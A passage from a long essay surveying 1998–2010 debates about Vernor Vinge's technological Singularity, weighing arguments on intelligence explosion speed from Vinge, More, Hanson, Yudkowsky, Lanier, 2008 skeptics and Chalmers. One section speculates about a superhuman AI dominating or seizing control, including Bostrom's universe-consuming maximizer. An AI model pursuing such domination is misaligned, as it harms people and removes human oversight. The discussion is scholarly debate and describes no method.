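2. no Singularity, because we never get beyond software engineering and fail to manage complexity;
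3. intelligence amplification, tied with
4. Metaman.

A fifth line held only three dots. "Fine-grained distribution" refers to vast numbers of small networked processors, many inside ordinary objects, that together become superhuman. In intelligence amplification, people work so closely with computers that the combination counts as superhuman. Vinge agreed that this might develop slowly, though it could be explosive once it happened. Metaman, from a book by Gregory Stock, is humanity and its machines growing into one superhuman whole. Vinge expected this takeoff to be very gentle.

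The scenario ranked first may still have a probability well below one half. Suppose Vinge had given the four scenarios probabilities of 0.25, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.15, and spread the remaining 0.25 over whatever the dots stood for. The first scenario would then have a three-in-four chance of not happening. The chance of a singularity would be higher, at least 0.55, because three of the four named scenarios are singularities. If the probabilities were instead 0.15, 0.14, 0.08 and 0.08, the order would be the same, but the three named singularities would add up to only 0.31.

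Vinge's order makes the first scenario at least as probable as the second, and the two can't both happen, so he can't have given a failure of software a probability above one half. The order doesn't show that he was unsure, since someone who gave the hard takeoff a probability of 0.95 could have written the same list. Better evidence of his doubt comes from seven years later, in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, where he called the Singularity "not at all a sure thing".

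Vinge's reasons for expecting a hard takeoff make it worth taking seriously, but they don't show that it is more likely than the alternatives. In a 2008 passage that Gizmodo reproduces, he based the possibility partly on how fast malicious programs such as the Slammer worm spread, and partly on the rise of humans, who could change things orders of magnitude faster than other animals.

### Murphy's Counterpoint

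He had explained his second-place scenario more carefully, in his reply to Max More. Vinge asked readers to pretend that it was 2050, that none of these events had happened, and that they had to write an essay on why this had been obvious all along. The barrier that seemed likeliest to him was "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". According to this rule, the maximum effectiveness of a software system, *S*, grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the effectiveness of its hardware, *H*:

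*S* = *k* log *H*.

Suppose, for example, that *k* is 1, logarithms are to base ten, and hardware power starts at a million and doubles every year.

| Years from the start | Hardware power | Maximum software effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^6 | 6 |
| 20 | 10^12 | 12 |
| 60 | 10^24 | 24 |
| 140 | 10^48 | 48 |

The hardware improves a millionfold in the first twenty years, and the software becomes twice as good. The next doubling of software takes forty years, and the one after that takes eighty. Exponential growth in hardware therefore produces software that improves linearly, by about 0.3 points a year.

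Vinge did not claim that the rule was true. He called his wording "a bungle", because he had given no quantitative meaning to the effectiveness of software. The table's figures also depend on the choice of units. If we measured hardware in units a thousand times larger, the first twenty years would triple the software, from 3 to 9. Only the general form of the rule stays the same in any units: each multiplication of hardware by a given factor adds the same amount to software.

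This does happen with some problems. In Edge's *One Half a Manifesto*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier pointed out that overhead often grows faster than programs and their data do, so a problem twice as large usually takes much more than twice as long. For example, if a program has to check every possible combination of the items on a list, each extra item doubles the work. If a computer can handle 30 items in an hour, one a million times faster can handle only 50. But Lanier also noted that some algorithms scale much worse than others. If the work grows with the square of the problem's size, a computer a million times faster can handle a problem a thousand times as large. Murphy's Counterpoint would block the singularity only if building a mind resembles the first kind of problem, and Vinge had no argument that it does.

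Even then, software that improves linearly keeps improving. If superhuman intelligence needed software of effectiveness 12, it would be possible after twenty years in the table. The Singularity would fail altogether only if weak software also stopped the hardware from improving.

### Telling the two futures apart

Vinge wanted signs that would show which of these futures was coming. Failed software projects were an obvious candidate. In the Counterpoint scenario, the Y2K problem (the trouble expected in 2000 from programs that stored years as two digits) would be only the first famous example, and large systems would keep going "down in flames" for decades. But he saw that some such disasters would also happen on the way to a singularity.

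He thought programmers' methods would be a better sign. If people still regarded building large systems as "software engineering", and their methods stayed deterministic, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they began to use non-deterministic, biological approaches to get the performance they wanted from very powerful hardware, a singularity was likely. In that case, in ten or fifteen years (between 2008 and 2013), the most powerful systems might best be described in animal terms. He thought people would trust even life-critical work to such systems, as they had depended on animals before (his example was Lassie), because the biological approach would probably be more reliable for very large projects.

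Vinge was right to prefer the second sign, and Bayes' rule shows why. Suppose someone thinks the two futures equally likely. She expects to see big software failures with probability 0.95 if the Counterpoint holds and 0.8 if a singularity is coming. When she sees them, her credence in the Counterpoint should rise only from 0.5 to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.8) ≈ 0.54.

Now suppose she expects biological methods to succeed with probability 0.1 in the first future and 0.7 in the second. If they succeed, her credence in the singularity should rise from 0.5 to 0.7 / 0.8, or about 0.88. These numbers are invented, but the failures would be weak evidence whenever their probabilities are nearly the same in both futures.

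Lanier gave a reason to doubt the biological sign. In the same Edge essay, he suggested that nature has its own software crisis because evolution has always been very slow. If so, programmers who turned to artificial evolution could remain stuck. The objection is weaker against some of the other methods Vinge had in mind. By 2005, Vinge was also describing future programming as embryology, sociology, and training or teaching, and training or teaching doesn't depend on natural selection.

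His reply to Sandberg added two economic signs to expect if the Singularity was developing. The most effective research groups would not suffer crippling shortages of scientists and engineers, and there would be persistent technological unemployment rather than jobs moving from one sector to another.

### The talks of 2005 and 2007

In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) advised an audience of programmers on "Defending against Futurology Foolishness". He told them to work out several credible scenarios rather than accept a trend extrapolation, "however sophisticated", or any single grand projection. They should then watch for the symptoms of each scenario, take advantage of opportunities and perhaps prevent some futures altogether. This advice is in tension with his 1993 essay, which based its expectation of superhuman intelligence within thirty years largely on a hardware trend.

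He then described four scenarios, three of them based on what can happen to exponential growth. In "The Machines Stop", growth ends in collapse. Semiconductors are in almost everything, and many of the parts are so alike that a single threat, such as an electromagnetic pulse, could destroy them together. In "Legacy Software Forever", growth levels off, perhaps because programmers can't manage complexity above a certain limit, and programming becomes a choice between digging through old code and rewriting what already exists. In the third, growth continues long enough to produce a singularity. The fourth, "Ubiquitous Law Enforcement", assumes a few more years of better hardware and some "malignant" improvements in software. He meant the four to mark out extremes and admitted that the method doesn't cover every possible surprise, so we can't expect their probabilities to add up to one.

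Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, a talk for a seminar on long-term thinking, gave the failure of software a history and a name, the "Age of Failed Dreams". It runs roughly as follows:

1. Projects that try to exploit more powerful hardware fail in more and more spectacular ways, until no amount of money can disguise it.
2. Large attempts at total automation also fail. A human flight controller occasionally lets two aircraft collide, but a bug in a fully automatic system could bring a dozen to the same point at once.
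3. Customers stop asking for more advanced hardware, since nobody can make proper use of it.
4. Manufacturers slow their improvement schedules, and Moore's law fails although no physical barrier is in sight.
5. Research on materials stagnates too, partly because it depended on new generations of computers.

This gives bad software a way to stop hardware progress, which Murphy's Counterpoint lacked. In 1993 Vinge had expected progress to stop because designers could not keep up, whereas here it stops because customers stop buying. The argument from customers seems weaker, because simple programs can also use faster machines, and Vinge expected data storage to be among the last things to stagnate and audio-visual entertainment to become extraordinarily good. James Bach, a software tester, had a similar suspicion about the programs, and in *The Future Will Need Us to Reboot It* (2007) he described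 the Singularity as an interesting and chilling idea "conceived by people who aren't testers".

In the scenario Vinge describes in his talk, the Singularity has not arrived by 2040, and old nerds in retirement homes are asking where it is. But near the beginning of the talk he included a note, for anyone who came across the slides out of context, that he still regarded the Singularity as "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for our near future".

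### What "non-catastrophic" leaves out

He had used almost the same words in both talks of 2005, and the qualifier "non-catastrophic" greatly weakens the claim. Suppose someone gives a civilization-ending catastrophe a probability of 0.5, the Singularity 0.2, a permanent failure of software 0.15 and everything else 0.15. She can sincerely call the Singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome while thinking there is a four-in-five chance that it won't happen. Even if she learned that no catastrophe was coming, her credence in the Singularity should rise only to 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4.

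Vinge did not say how much probability he was reserving for other futures. He referred his audiences to *Our Final Hour*, a book by the astronomer Martin Rees about the many ways civilization might end. His own greatest worry in 2007 was a return to the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. He thought people had forgotten how narrowly the world got through the years from 1970 to 1990, when governments might have used tens of thousands of warheads within days. He considered a new standoff "very plausible" and, with environmental stress added, a very plausible way for civilization to die.

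Vinge's earlier remarks don't quite fit with this. In 1998 he told Brin that self-destruction seemed quite a plausible scenario. He told Sandberg that weapons of mass destruction might well be used again, but would probably have little effect on technical progress. None of the four named entries in his ranking of 15 September is a war or plague, though the ranking was not limited to non-catastrophic outcomes. If he meant it to cover everything, he considered catastrophe no more likely than Metaman at the time. He may have become more pessimistic by 2007, or he may never have included catastrophes in the ranking.

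The phrase is also ambiguous about singularities that go badly. In the September 2005 slides, Vinge pointed out that the Singularity could be catastrophic, and he found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard takeoff. If a disastrous singularity counts as a catastrophe, his comparison covers only singularities that go well, and the total probability of a singularity is higher than the comparison suggests.

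For the futures without a singularity, he sketched three long-run possibilities: a return to nuclear confrontation, a peaceful golden age, and a "Wheel of Time" in which civilization repeatedly falls and recovers. He feared that the last was much more plausible than the golden age. He thought that self-sufficient settlements away from Earth would help in all three cases, and that space settlement would probably matter in a singularity as well. Scenarios are useful for finding plans like this, which help whichever future comes. The probabilities can still matter if the plan is expensive, since someone who thinks that civilization is in little danger has less reason to pay for a colony in the asteroid belt.

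### Porter's matrix

Vinge's four scenarios were only a few of a very large number. In the 1998 symposium, Mitchell Porter, an Australian transhumanist, had proposed a systematic way to find the others. He suggested collecting all the singularity scenarios, including those in which no singularity happens, and looking for the assumptions that separate them. Each assumption answers a question, and each question becomes one axis of a "scenario matrix". Each cell is one possible set of answers, so every known scenario fits in a cell, and an empty cell represents a scenario that nobody has developed.

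The matrix has 3^6 = 729 cells, one for each combination of answers to six questions with three possible answers each. Some combinations are contradictory, such as a hard takeoff in a world where nobody ever creates superintelligence. Vinge noted that concentrating on three or four cases can be powerful in some scenario work, but he found Porter's "spreadsheet" attractive for the Singularity and thought a science-fiction writer could find stories in nearly every cell.

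Even a complete list of cells does not include their probabilities. Porter seems to have known this. On 20 September, in the last of the 15 selected posts by Finney and colleagues, he jokingly claimed to know how the Singularity would turn out because he had written down some possibilities and tossed a coin. He concluded, among other things, that people would probably achieve superintelligence within decades.

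### Hanson's complaint

The obvious objection is that someone who offers many scenarios can hardly be wrong. Vinge's scenarios include both a hard takeoff and a failure of the software, so he could claim to have anticipated either. Hanson had been pressing him for something firmer since the start of the debate. On 7 September, Hanson asked exactly what Vinge was claiming about the speed of change, and said that the timing would need a further account of how rapidly progress increases with processor speed. Yudkowsky agreed with part of this, although he was on the other side. In the thread *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, he called Vinge's view correct but too abstract, and said that a debate needed a specific model with "challengeable assumptions".

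On 16 September, in another of the posts by Finney and colleagues, Hanson gave up on getting such a model. He found Vinge's concept too loose and complained that Vinge was "not willing to elaborate on or defend" his opinions about timing and speed. He compared Vinge to Eric Drexler, who had written extensively on nanotechnology and privately expressed dramatic opinions about its timing but, as far as Hanson knew, had not defended them in public.

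Hanson was a little unfair to suggest that Vinge hadn't committed to a view. Vinge had ranked the possibilities by likelihood in the message Hanson was answering, with a very hard takeoff first, but Hanson cut that part from his quotation. He was right, though, that Vinge hadn't defended his view. Vinge gave hardly any reasons for the ranking, and a critic can't examine a ranking that rests on intuition.

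Vinge's answer, as far as he had one, was to watch for symptoms. He told Yudkowsky that "we must watch events as they actually unfold" and compare them with the scenarios people had imagined. This is reasonable when nobody has a good model, and it involves more commitment than Hanson allowed. Events can count against a prediction that hardware curves should level off in the early 2000s if no singularity is coming. But the symptoms are loosely defined. Vinge never specified how many failed projects would indicate the Counterpoint, or how much of programming would have to become biological, and he introduced the biological sign as "more-than-usually-errant speculation".

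The symptoms are also better evidence of whether a singularity will come than of when, and Hanson had asked about the timing. In July 2010, Vinge (2010) told a conference on applications of artificial intelligence that his friends now asked him whether things were on schedule. He said he still considered the Singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome, and he kept his window of 2005 to 2030. He added that computers still seemed to be on track with Moravec's hardware projections, which gives some support for the date but is a trend extrapolation of the kind he had told the programmers not to accept.

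## The case that it is unlikely or poorly supported

When Vinge explained the Singularity to people, far more of them doubted that a machine could reach the human level than doubted his account of what would follow. Max More noted this in his 1998 comment and said his own reaction was the opposite. He had "no doubt" that human-level AI would come eventually, but he did not expect it to set off an explosion, and Robin Hanson largely agreed with him. Others, including Jaron Lanier and several contributors to a 2008 issue of the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, doubted that people could build such a machine soon, or saw no evidence for the forecast. A working human-level machine would answer much of Lanier's case, but it would not address More's doubt that an explosion would follow.

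### More's Surge

More found two assumptions in Vinge's scenario. One was that superintelligence follows human-level AI quickly and almost automatically. The other was that once a greater-than-human mind exists, everything changes within hours, days or at most a few weeks.

More granted that a human-level machine could become superhuman in a weak sense just by running faster. But he argued that speed doesn't supply new abilities, borrowing Vinge's example of a dog that thinks very fast but still can't play chess. A very fast human-level mind would keep the human limits on imagination and on long chains of reasoning. It would also have to wait for the results of experiments and need the cooperation of slower minds. A few such minds would make little difference to the world, and even millions working together would bring "impressively swift improvements" rather than a radical break.

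More also asked why human-level machines should be good at making smarter ones. People already have human-level intelligence, and cognitive scientists have not managed to raise it. One machine may think faster than one person, but a community of researchers can make up for that by dividing the work. He thought more speed would not help much without better ideas about what intelligence is. He accepted that superintelligence, once achieved, would make the next step easier, but thought that getting there might still take years, decades or even centuries.

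The comparison with cognitive scientists is weaker than it looks because a program, unlike a human researcher, could edit its own code and try out a change on a copy of itself overnight. It would still need good ideas, as More said, but it could test bad ones far more easily. Copying a trained program would also take minutes, while training a human researcher takes more than twenty years.

His doubt about the second assumption was mostly economic. A superintelligence that wants to change the world needs money and the help of people, companies and other machines, and it would have to work mostly at their pace. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, with six spent on thinking and planning and four on trials and waiting for other people. A mind a thousand times faster would finish the thinking and planning in about two days, but the trials and waiting would still take four years, so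 the whole project would go only two and a half times as fast.

More's example was the office computer. Businesses had used computers for decades, but productivity gains began to appear only a few years before he wrote, once companies had reorganized their work around the machines. He made an exception for a world in which full-blown nanotechnology and robotics arrive before superintelligence. He thought superintelligence would most likely come from joining people and machines, which would let it spread fast and make change quicker, but he still expected no more than a Surge.

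The novelist and physicist Gregory Benford briefly made a similar point, writing that every singularity can be made non-singular by "a simple resistive term". In the simplest equations, a child on a frictionless swing, pushed in time with its motion, would swing higher without limit, but a term for friction keeps the height finite. Benford counted technical failures and the envy of everyone left behind as forms of friction.

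This kind of argument depends on how much of the work has to wait for the outside world. If only one percent of a research project does, doing the rest a thousand times faster makes the whole project about ninety times faster. Programming may be like that, because its experiments run on computers. In the same symposium Yudkowsky placed the runaway process "on a software level", where More's institutions and factories would slow it least. More's case is therefore stronger about how a superintelligence would affect the world than about how long one would take to appear. He recognized the difference, and wrote that even if superintelligence arrived suddenly, its effects would be gradual.

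### Hanson's rising difficulty

Hanson examined the assumptions that make an intelligence explosion seem unavoidable. People often imagine a single engineer trying to make itself 1 percent smarter. They assume that greater intelligence shortens every mental task and that each further 1 percent is as hard as the last. On those assumptions, the engineer's intelligence becomes infinite within a finite time.

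For example, suppose the first improvement takes a month. The designer is then 1 percent faster, so the second takes 1/1.01 of a month, the third 1/1.01² and so on. The time for infinitely many improvements is

1 + 1/1.01 + 1/1.01² + … = 101 months,

or a little under eight and a half years.

If the task gets harder, so that each improvement needs 1 percent more work than the one before, the extra work cancels the extra speed, and every improvement takes a month. If each needs 2 percent more, every improvement takes slightly longer than the last.

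| Intelligence compared with the start | Constant difficulty | Each step 1% harder | Each step 2% harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times (70 improvements) | 51 months | 70 months | 100 months |
| 4 times (140 improvements) | 76 months | 140 months | 300 months |
| 16 times (280 improvements) | 95 months | 280 months | 1,493 months |
| 1,000 times (695 improvements) | 101 months | 695 months | about 95,000 months |

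The designer becomes smarter in every column, and a smarter designer always does a given task faster, but intelligence explodes only when difficulty stays constant. If each step is 1 percent harder than the last, intelligence grows exponentially and doubles about every six years. If each step is 2 percent harder, it grows roughly linearly, and a thousandfold gain takes almost eight thousand years.

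Hanson had no measurement of how quickly the difficulty rises, but he expected it to rise because people usually make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable concepts early, so the benefit of extra schooling eventually falls, even though students also learn how to learn. Factory workers improve with practice, but more and more slowly. Average IQ scores rose greatly over the twentieth century as people found better ways to think and teach, but the rise was steady rather than accelerating. Computers had made engineers much more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's law because, as Hanson put it, "while engineers got smarter, their design tasks got harder."

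Chip design is the case most like the one in dispute, because each generation of chips helps to design the next. It is also the least discouraging for believers, because a constant doubling time matches the middle column, where progress never slows down. Moore's law is therefore evidence against an infinite explosion but not against machines far beyond the human level within decades. Schooling and factory work look more like the last column, but students and workers improve with a brain whose basic design stays the same, and Good's machine would not have that limit. Good's argument depends on how fast improvement would get harder for a mind that redesigns itself, and Hanson's examples don't settle that.

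He also objected that smarter or faster thinking lowers the cost of some kinds of production once, so it raises world output once and need not make later economic growth any faster. If output grows by 3 percent a year and better thinking adds a one-time 20 percent, the world moves about six years ahead of its old path and stays there. This is correct for a single improvement, but a long series of improvements would itself be faster growth. Whether such a series is possible depends again on how hard each improvement is to make.

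### The replies of September 1998

In the open debate on the Extropians list, Hanson narrowed the disagreement to timing. He thought most thoughtful people would accept that superhuman AI might well appear if our descendants improved their technology for another billion years. Vinge expected it within decades, with a transformed world a few years later. He argued by analogy that computers will test changes faster than people do in their heads, just as people test them faster than natural selection does in the real world. Hanson took this to mean that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors involved. He objected that progress had accelerated enormously over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed. He added that the rate of progress hardly rose in the twentieth century, even though computers became vastly faster.

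Hal Finney, a programmer, replied the same day in one of the posts that he and colleagues selected. He agreed that many things affect progress and thought that Vinge probably had no simple proportion in mind. Computer simulations can be faster, larger and more detailed than those a person can imagine, and Finney gave the example of the chess machine Deep Blue, which could examine billions of positions. He suggested that such tools play little part below a certain threshold. Within a few decades, computers would account for most of the thinking power on Earth. If they also had problem-solving methods as good as ours, and their total power grew to thousands and then millions of times humanity's, the ability to solve problems might grow by a similar factor.

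The threshold explains why fast computers had made so little difference by 1998, but it also makes the claim hard to test, since Finney didn't say where the threshold was. Hanson replied that even if total computing power was what mattered, and it kept growing at its present rate, the doubling time would be about two years. He wasn't sure that this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. It would be slow compared with a takeoff that lasts a month, but an economy that doubled every two years would be 32 times as large after a decade. The world economy of 1998 took roughly twenty years to double, and even Hanson's skeptical estimate would mean by far the fastest growth in history.

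Finney also predicted a "social shear", in which laboratories would produce new ideas faster than society could absorb them. Hanson answered that growth had long been like this, and that there had always been more ideas than people could put to use.

On 18 September Hanson addressed an argument from Yudkowsky's essay *Staring into the Singularity*, the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth. It starts from computers that double in speed every two years. Once machines as capable as people do the research, each doubling still takes two years of their own time, but they think twice as fast after each one. The doublings therefore take two calendar years, then one year, then six months, then three months, and so on. These times add up to four years, at which point computing power is infinite.

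Hanson asked whose thinking was supposed to set the pace. If everyone's thinking counted, the rule did not fit history, because the human population grew for thousands of years without improving computers, and had tripled since 1930 without a matching drop in the doubling time. If only hardware designers' thinking counted, he doubted that doubling their number next year would halve the doubling time. He also did not believe that a crowd of computer researchers in 1700 would have achieved much.

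Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the passage as an illustration of positive feedback, not as a technical argument. He considered it pessimistic because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought. He mainly argued that a world in which machines can speed up research no longer follows the human progress curve. The rate of progress then depends on how much progress has already been made, and such feedback tends to lead to "unreasonable" extremes. He also suspected that skeptics who would accept a singularity in a million years were just choosing a speed they felt comfortable with.

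This reply doesn't meet Hanson's objection. All three columns of the table contain positive feedback, and two of them never explode. Yudkowsky needed a reason to think the feedback would grow faster than the difficulty, and he relied on his own judgment as a programmer. He thought that with computing power equal to a brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could produce a superhuman intelligence within five years. Nobody else on the list could check that judgment, and it was not the specific model he had called for in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* as the alternative to "battling analogies".

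Damien Sullivan objected that computers were already helping to improve computers. Engineers design and test each new chip on machines built from the last one, so "constant, unenhanced minds" had not produced Moore's law. He also thought it misleading to compare all computing with all human thought, because most human thought goes on seeing, hearing, talking and dealing with office politics. An engineer can give only a small share of it to designing a chip, and computers already add a good deal to that share. Sullivan agreed that the obvious next step was for machines to have the ideas as well, but he did not see why the result would be explosive as opposed to exponential.

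### Domination and the cutting edge

The physicist Michael Nielsen, who worked on quantum computing, was willing to assume that people would build machines smarter than themselves within a few decades, but he doubted that the machines would take over. He used the name "Dominant AI" for a machine that seizes control of every area in which people care about being in charge, and he called its arrival "highly questionable". He pointed out that great intelligence doesn't always come with a wish to rule. The physicist Richard Feynman, for example, never ran for president. Humans and bacteria both have a good claim to be the dominant species on Earth, depending on what "dominant" means. Smart machines might likewise occupy a niche that people hardly use and have no reason to compete with us. We might even find uses for them, as we did for the mold that makes penicillin.

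A species can suffer badly from a neighbor that has no interest in its niche, which weakens Nielsen's argument. People who drain a marsh to build houses harm the frogs without competing with them. Bostrom, commenting in the same symposium, imagined a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible. He found it hard to see why anyone would build one, but it would leave little room for other species. Nielsen's examples show that domination doesn't follow from intelligence alone, but they give little idea of how likely it is.

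Sandberg added an argument from the history of technology. One group can gain unlimited power from an invention only if nobody else can stop it, hide from it or build something similar. The group must also be able to detect rivals and be willing to act against them, even at the risk of desperate counterattacks. The United States did not meet these conditions when it alone had nuclear weapons. Sandberg thought that superintelligence would likewise emerge among competing groups, after much research and many prototypes. He also doubted that a small group could get far ahead in everything, because modern projects need specialists from so many fields. His argument is strong if the transition is slow, but in a very hard takeoff, a lead of a few weeks might be enough, and the specialists might be copies of one program.

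In the symposium, Sullivan doubted that a singularity would leave everyone behind. He thought it was largely "a matter of perspective", because someone who stands still while others advance will be bewildered, like a hunter-gatherer who meets an industrial society. But he found it "unsupported and implausible" that even people who cause the changes or follow them closely, and who keep revising their picture of the world, would be unable to understand what was happening. He believed that the rest of humanity could keep up too, though perhaps only with much better schools than the ones he remembered.

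Hanson argued that people could understand much smarter minds. Vinge had compared us to goldfish, but Hanson thought a goldfish fails to understand people because it can't think abstractly at all. He thought that once a mind can think abstractly, it can follow almost anything explained in enough detail, and that even some very stupid computers can do this. Finney noted that even insects can predict the things about us that matter to them, since butterflies avoid people and lice live on them successfully.

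These arguments are persuasive about what people could understand with unlimited time. Sullivan relied on time when he wrote that any open-minded person could grasp what a superior being does "given time and data". If minds a thousand times faster than ours did a thousand years of science in one year, each result might be clear, but even leading experts would have time to read only a tiny fraction of them. Whether that happens depends on the speed of the transition, so Sullivan's doubt is only as strong as More's and Hanson's.

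### Lanier and the missing software

Jaron Lanier questioned the machine itself, which More had taken for granted. In an essay that Edge published in 2000, he attacked six beliefs that he called "cybernetic totalism". The sixth was that computers would soon, perhaps in about 2020, overwhelm everything else, including people. He asked readers to judge his case against the sixth separately from his views on the other five, which were more philosophical.

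Lanier mainly argued that somebody has to write the software that starts the process, and that people had given "absolutely no evidence of being able to write such software". Believers therefore hoped that computers would become smart on their own, usually through artificial evolution. Lanier thought they were confusing the ideal computers of theory with real ones, which fail for reasons people can't always find and carry the mistakes of old programs forward for years. The introduction to Lanier (2001), *Excerpts from "One Half of a Manifesto"*, contrasts measurable gains in hardware with a lack of qualitative gains in software. *Jaron Lanier*, a profile in the Los Angeles Times, reports that he joked that a "Planet of Help Desks" was more likely than a singularity.

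Lanier was right that nobody in 2000 could point to a program on its way to human-level intelligence. But the failure of earlier programs was only weak evidence that later ones would fail. Kurzweil and Vinge thought the computers of the time were much too weak, so they would also have expected every attempt before 2000 to fail. Lanier also treated the hope that software would develop by itself as a way of avoiding the problem, but it is a real alternative, because a programmer who writes a good learning procedure doesn't have to know in advance everything the program will learn.

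In the same essay, Lanier also questioned Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. In the test, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. If the judge can't, Turing took the machine to have become intelligent. Lanier answered that the judge may have become less intelligent instead. He thought this was already happening, for example when Americans borrowed money they didn't need so that a simple program would give them a better credit rating. (The software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor later bet Kurzweil that no machine would pass the test by 2029.) Lanier's warning is a good one about tests that rely on human impressions, but it is less relevant to the intelligence explosion, because a machine can design a faster chip whether or not anyone thinks it is intelligent.

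Lanier also complained that people who believe in AI put up with bad software, such as word processors that guess wrongly at what the user wants to type. He called this an argument for the advantages of *not believing* in AI. That argument could be correct even if human-level AI were ten years away.

The people Lanier criticized conceded some of his points. In *One Half an Argument*, his reply on Edge, Kurzweil accepts at least one of Lanier's six objections, the one against dismissing subjective experience, but that objection has no bearing on any forecast. In the email thread *Re: "Cybernetic Totalism?"*, Sandberg took Lanier's target to be the "unconsidered" version of the ideology and agreed with him to some extent. He admitted that a lot of writing on the subject was badly thought out, including some of his own.

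### The skeptics of 2008

In June 2008 *IEEE Spectrum* published a special issue on the singularity. The editor's introduction, *Waiting for the Rapture*, says that most of the half-dozen invited contributors were not on record for or against the idea. Several concluded that a singularity was unlikely in the near future, which counts for a little more than it would from a panel of known opponents.

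*The Consciousness Conundrum*, an IEEE Spectrum article by the science journalist John Horgan, argues that the brain is far too complex to replicate in a computer soon. Horgan had asked neuroscientists about Kurzweil's plan to copy the brain. Zorpette and Horgan report that Eric Kandel said nobody had any idea how a brain produces a conscious mind. Gerald Edelman said that believers badly underestimated the brain's complexity, since a single neuron can have up to 100,000 connections that keep forming and dissolving. Kurzweil's estimate used 1,000 connections per neuron. Steven Rose suspected that much of the brain's computing happens above or below the level of single neurons, through genes and hormones, so its total power might be many orders of magnitude greater than the usual estimate.

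Computers that double in speed every year would fairly soon make up for Kurzweil's low estimate of the brain's power. The larger problem for him is that neuroscientists didn't know the brain's code. Information may lie in how often a neuron fires, in the exact timing between its signals, or in large groups of neurons that fire together, and Wolf Singer thought that the brain probably uses many codes at once. A scanner with better resolution doesn't reveal which code a given signal belongs to. This is strong evidence against Kurzweil's date for copying a brain, but it has little bearing on machines that work in some other way, which Good, Vinge and Yudkowsky all allowed for.

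In a passage from Zorpette and Horgan reproduced on a blog, Horgan concludes that the singularity is "a religious rather than a scientific vision". This is a claim about why people believe in the singularity, and the neuroscientists' evidence does not depend on it.

The neuroscientists Koch and Tononi (2008) expected people to build a conscious machine eventually, though perhaps not in the way popular scenarios imagined. In their theory, consciousness depends on how much information a system generates as a single whole. A camera sensor with a million light detectors can record an immense number of different pictures, but each detector works alone, so the sensor isn't conscious. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, is a powerful computer, yet people who lose much of it remain conscious.

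The editor of the issue considered a conscious machine central to every version of the singularity. Koch and Tononi's own example suggests otherwise. If the cerebellum can compute so much while adding almost nothing to consciousness, a machine might be superb at designing other machines and experience nothing at all. Good's argument requires only the designing. Much of the issue therefore answered a question on which the intelligence explosion doesn't depend. (It was not uniformly skeptical either. The roboticist Rodney Brooks saw no reason in principle why people could not build a machine with human-level intelligence and emotions.)

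The philosopher Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, objected to how people arrive at the singularity by taking exponential growth to its logical conclusion, and to a story so bold that it "pushes aside incredulity". An archived copy of Wikipedia's *Technological singularity* also lists Gordon Moore among the doubters, although others often cite his law in support of the idea. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was milder in *The Singularity Is Far*. He thought superintelligent AI and uploaded minds were possible within a century but "not quite so likely as commonly supposed", and that they were no excuse for neglecting war, poverty or climate change.

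### Pinker's objection and Chalmers's argument

The psychologist Steven Pinker, the bluntest of the 2008 skeptics, saw no reason at all to believe in a coming singularity. He argued that being able to imagine a future is no evidence that it is likely or even possible, since the futurists of his childhood had imagined domed cities and commuting by jet pack, which never arrived. He added that processing power does not solve problems by magic.

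Pinker is generally right that imagining a technology hardly changes its probability, since people imagine both things that later happen and things that never do. But his examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because he chose technologies that failed. A fair sample of old predictions would also include moon landings and video calls. If 20 of every 100 imagined technologies had arrived, the starting estimate for a new one would be 0.2, which is low but well above zero. Engineers could also have built a domed city, one of his examples, if anyone had wanted to pay for it, whereas companies and armies already pay for each small improvement in machine intelligence.

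Pinker's rule is a good answer to someone who has only a vivid picture of the future. Good and Vinge had arguments as well, and the philosopher David Chalmers later set out the strongest one step by step. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, wrote "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far above the cleverest human as that person is above a mouse. The argument runs:

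1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Every line also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their ability to create other intelligent beings, such as a war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. Chalmers did not define the word to include everything that might prevent a singularity, because the conclusion would then be almost empty.

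Chalmers had two arguments for the first premise. The first was that the brain is a machine, and people will probably be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behavior. The second was that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people who use foresight should be able to do the same much faster. The second argument is a direct reply to Pinker because it starts from something that has happened. It leaves open how lucky evolution was and how long its history would take to reproduce. Chalmers also admitted that every path to AI so far had proved surprisingly difficult.

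Whether the second premise holds depends on the method used to create human-level intelligence. Ordinary reproduction creates it but gives no way to go further, since "better sex" does not produce geniuses. Copying a brain has the same limit, because a more accurate copy would be no smarter. Chalmers expected a program that learns or evolves to avoid this limit, because people could keep improving the procedure.

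The third premise is Good's explosion. It relies on the assumption Hanson had attacked, which Chalmers called the proportionality thesis. This thesis holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. It fails if a 10 percent gain leads to a further gain of 5 percent, then 2.5 percent and so on, in which case intelligence never rises more than about 21 percent above its starting level. Chalmers regarded diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious objection to the argument's structure, but was inclined to reject it. He wrote that the difference between Turing and an average person is small on any broad scale of minds, yet Turing helped to give us the computer while the average person designs nothing of importance.

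The Turing example is suggestive but not very strong. It compares two people at a time when the next invention was within a gifted person's reach, and Hanson argued that later inventions are harder. Chalmers acknowledged that the result also depends on how one measures intelligence. A scale on which each machine scores 10 percent higher than the last can always be redrawn, for instance with logarithms, so that the gains are constant and show no explosion.

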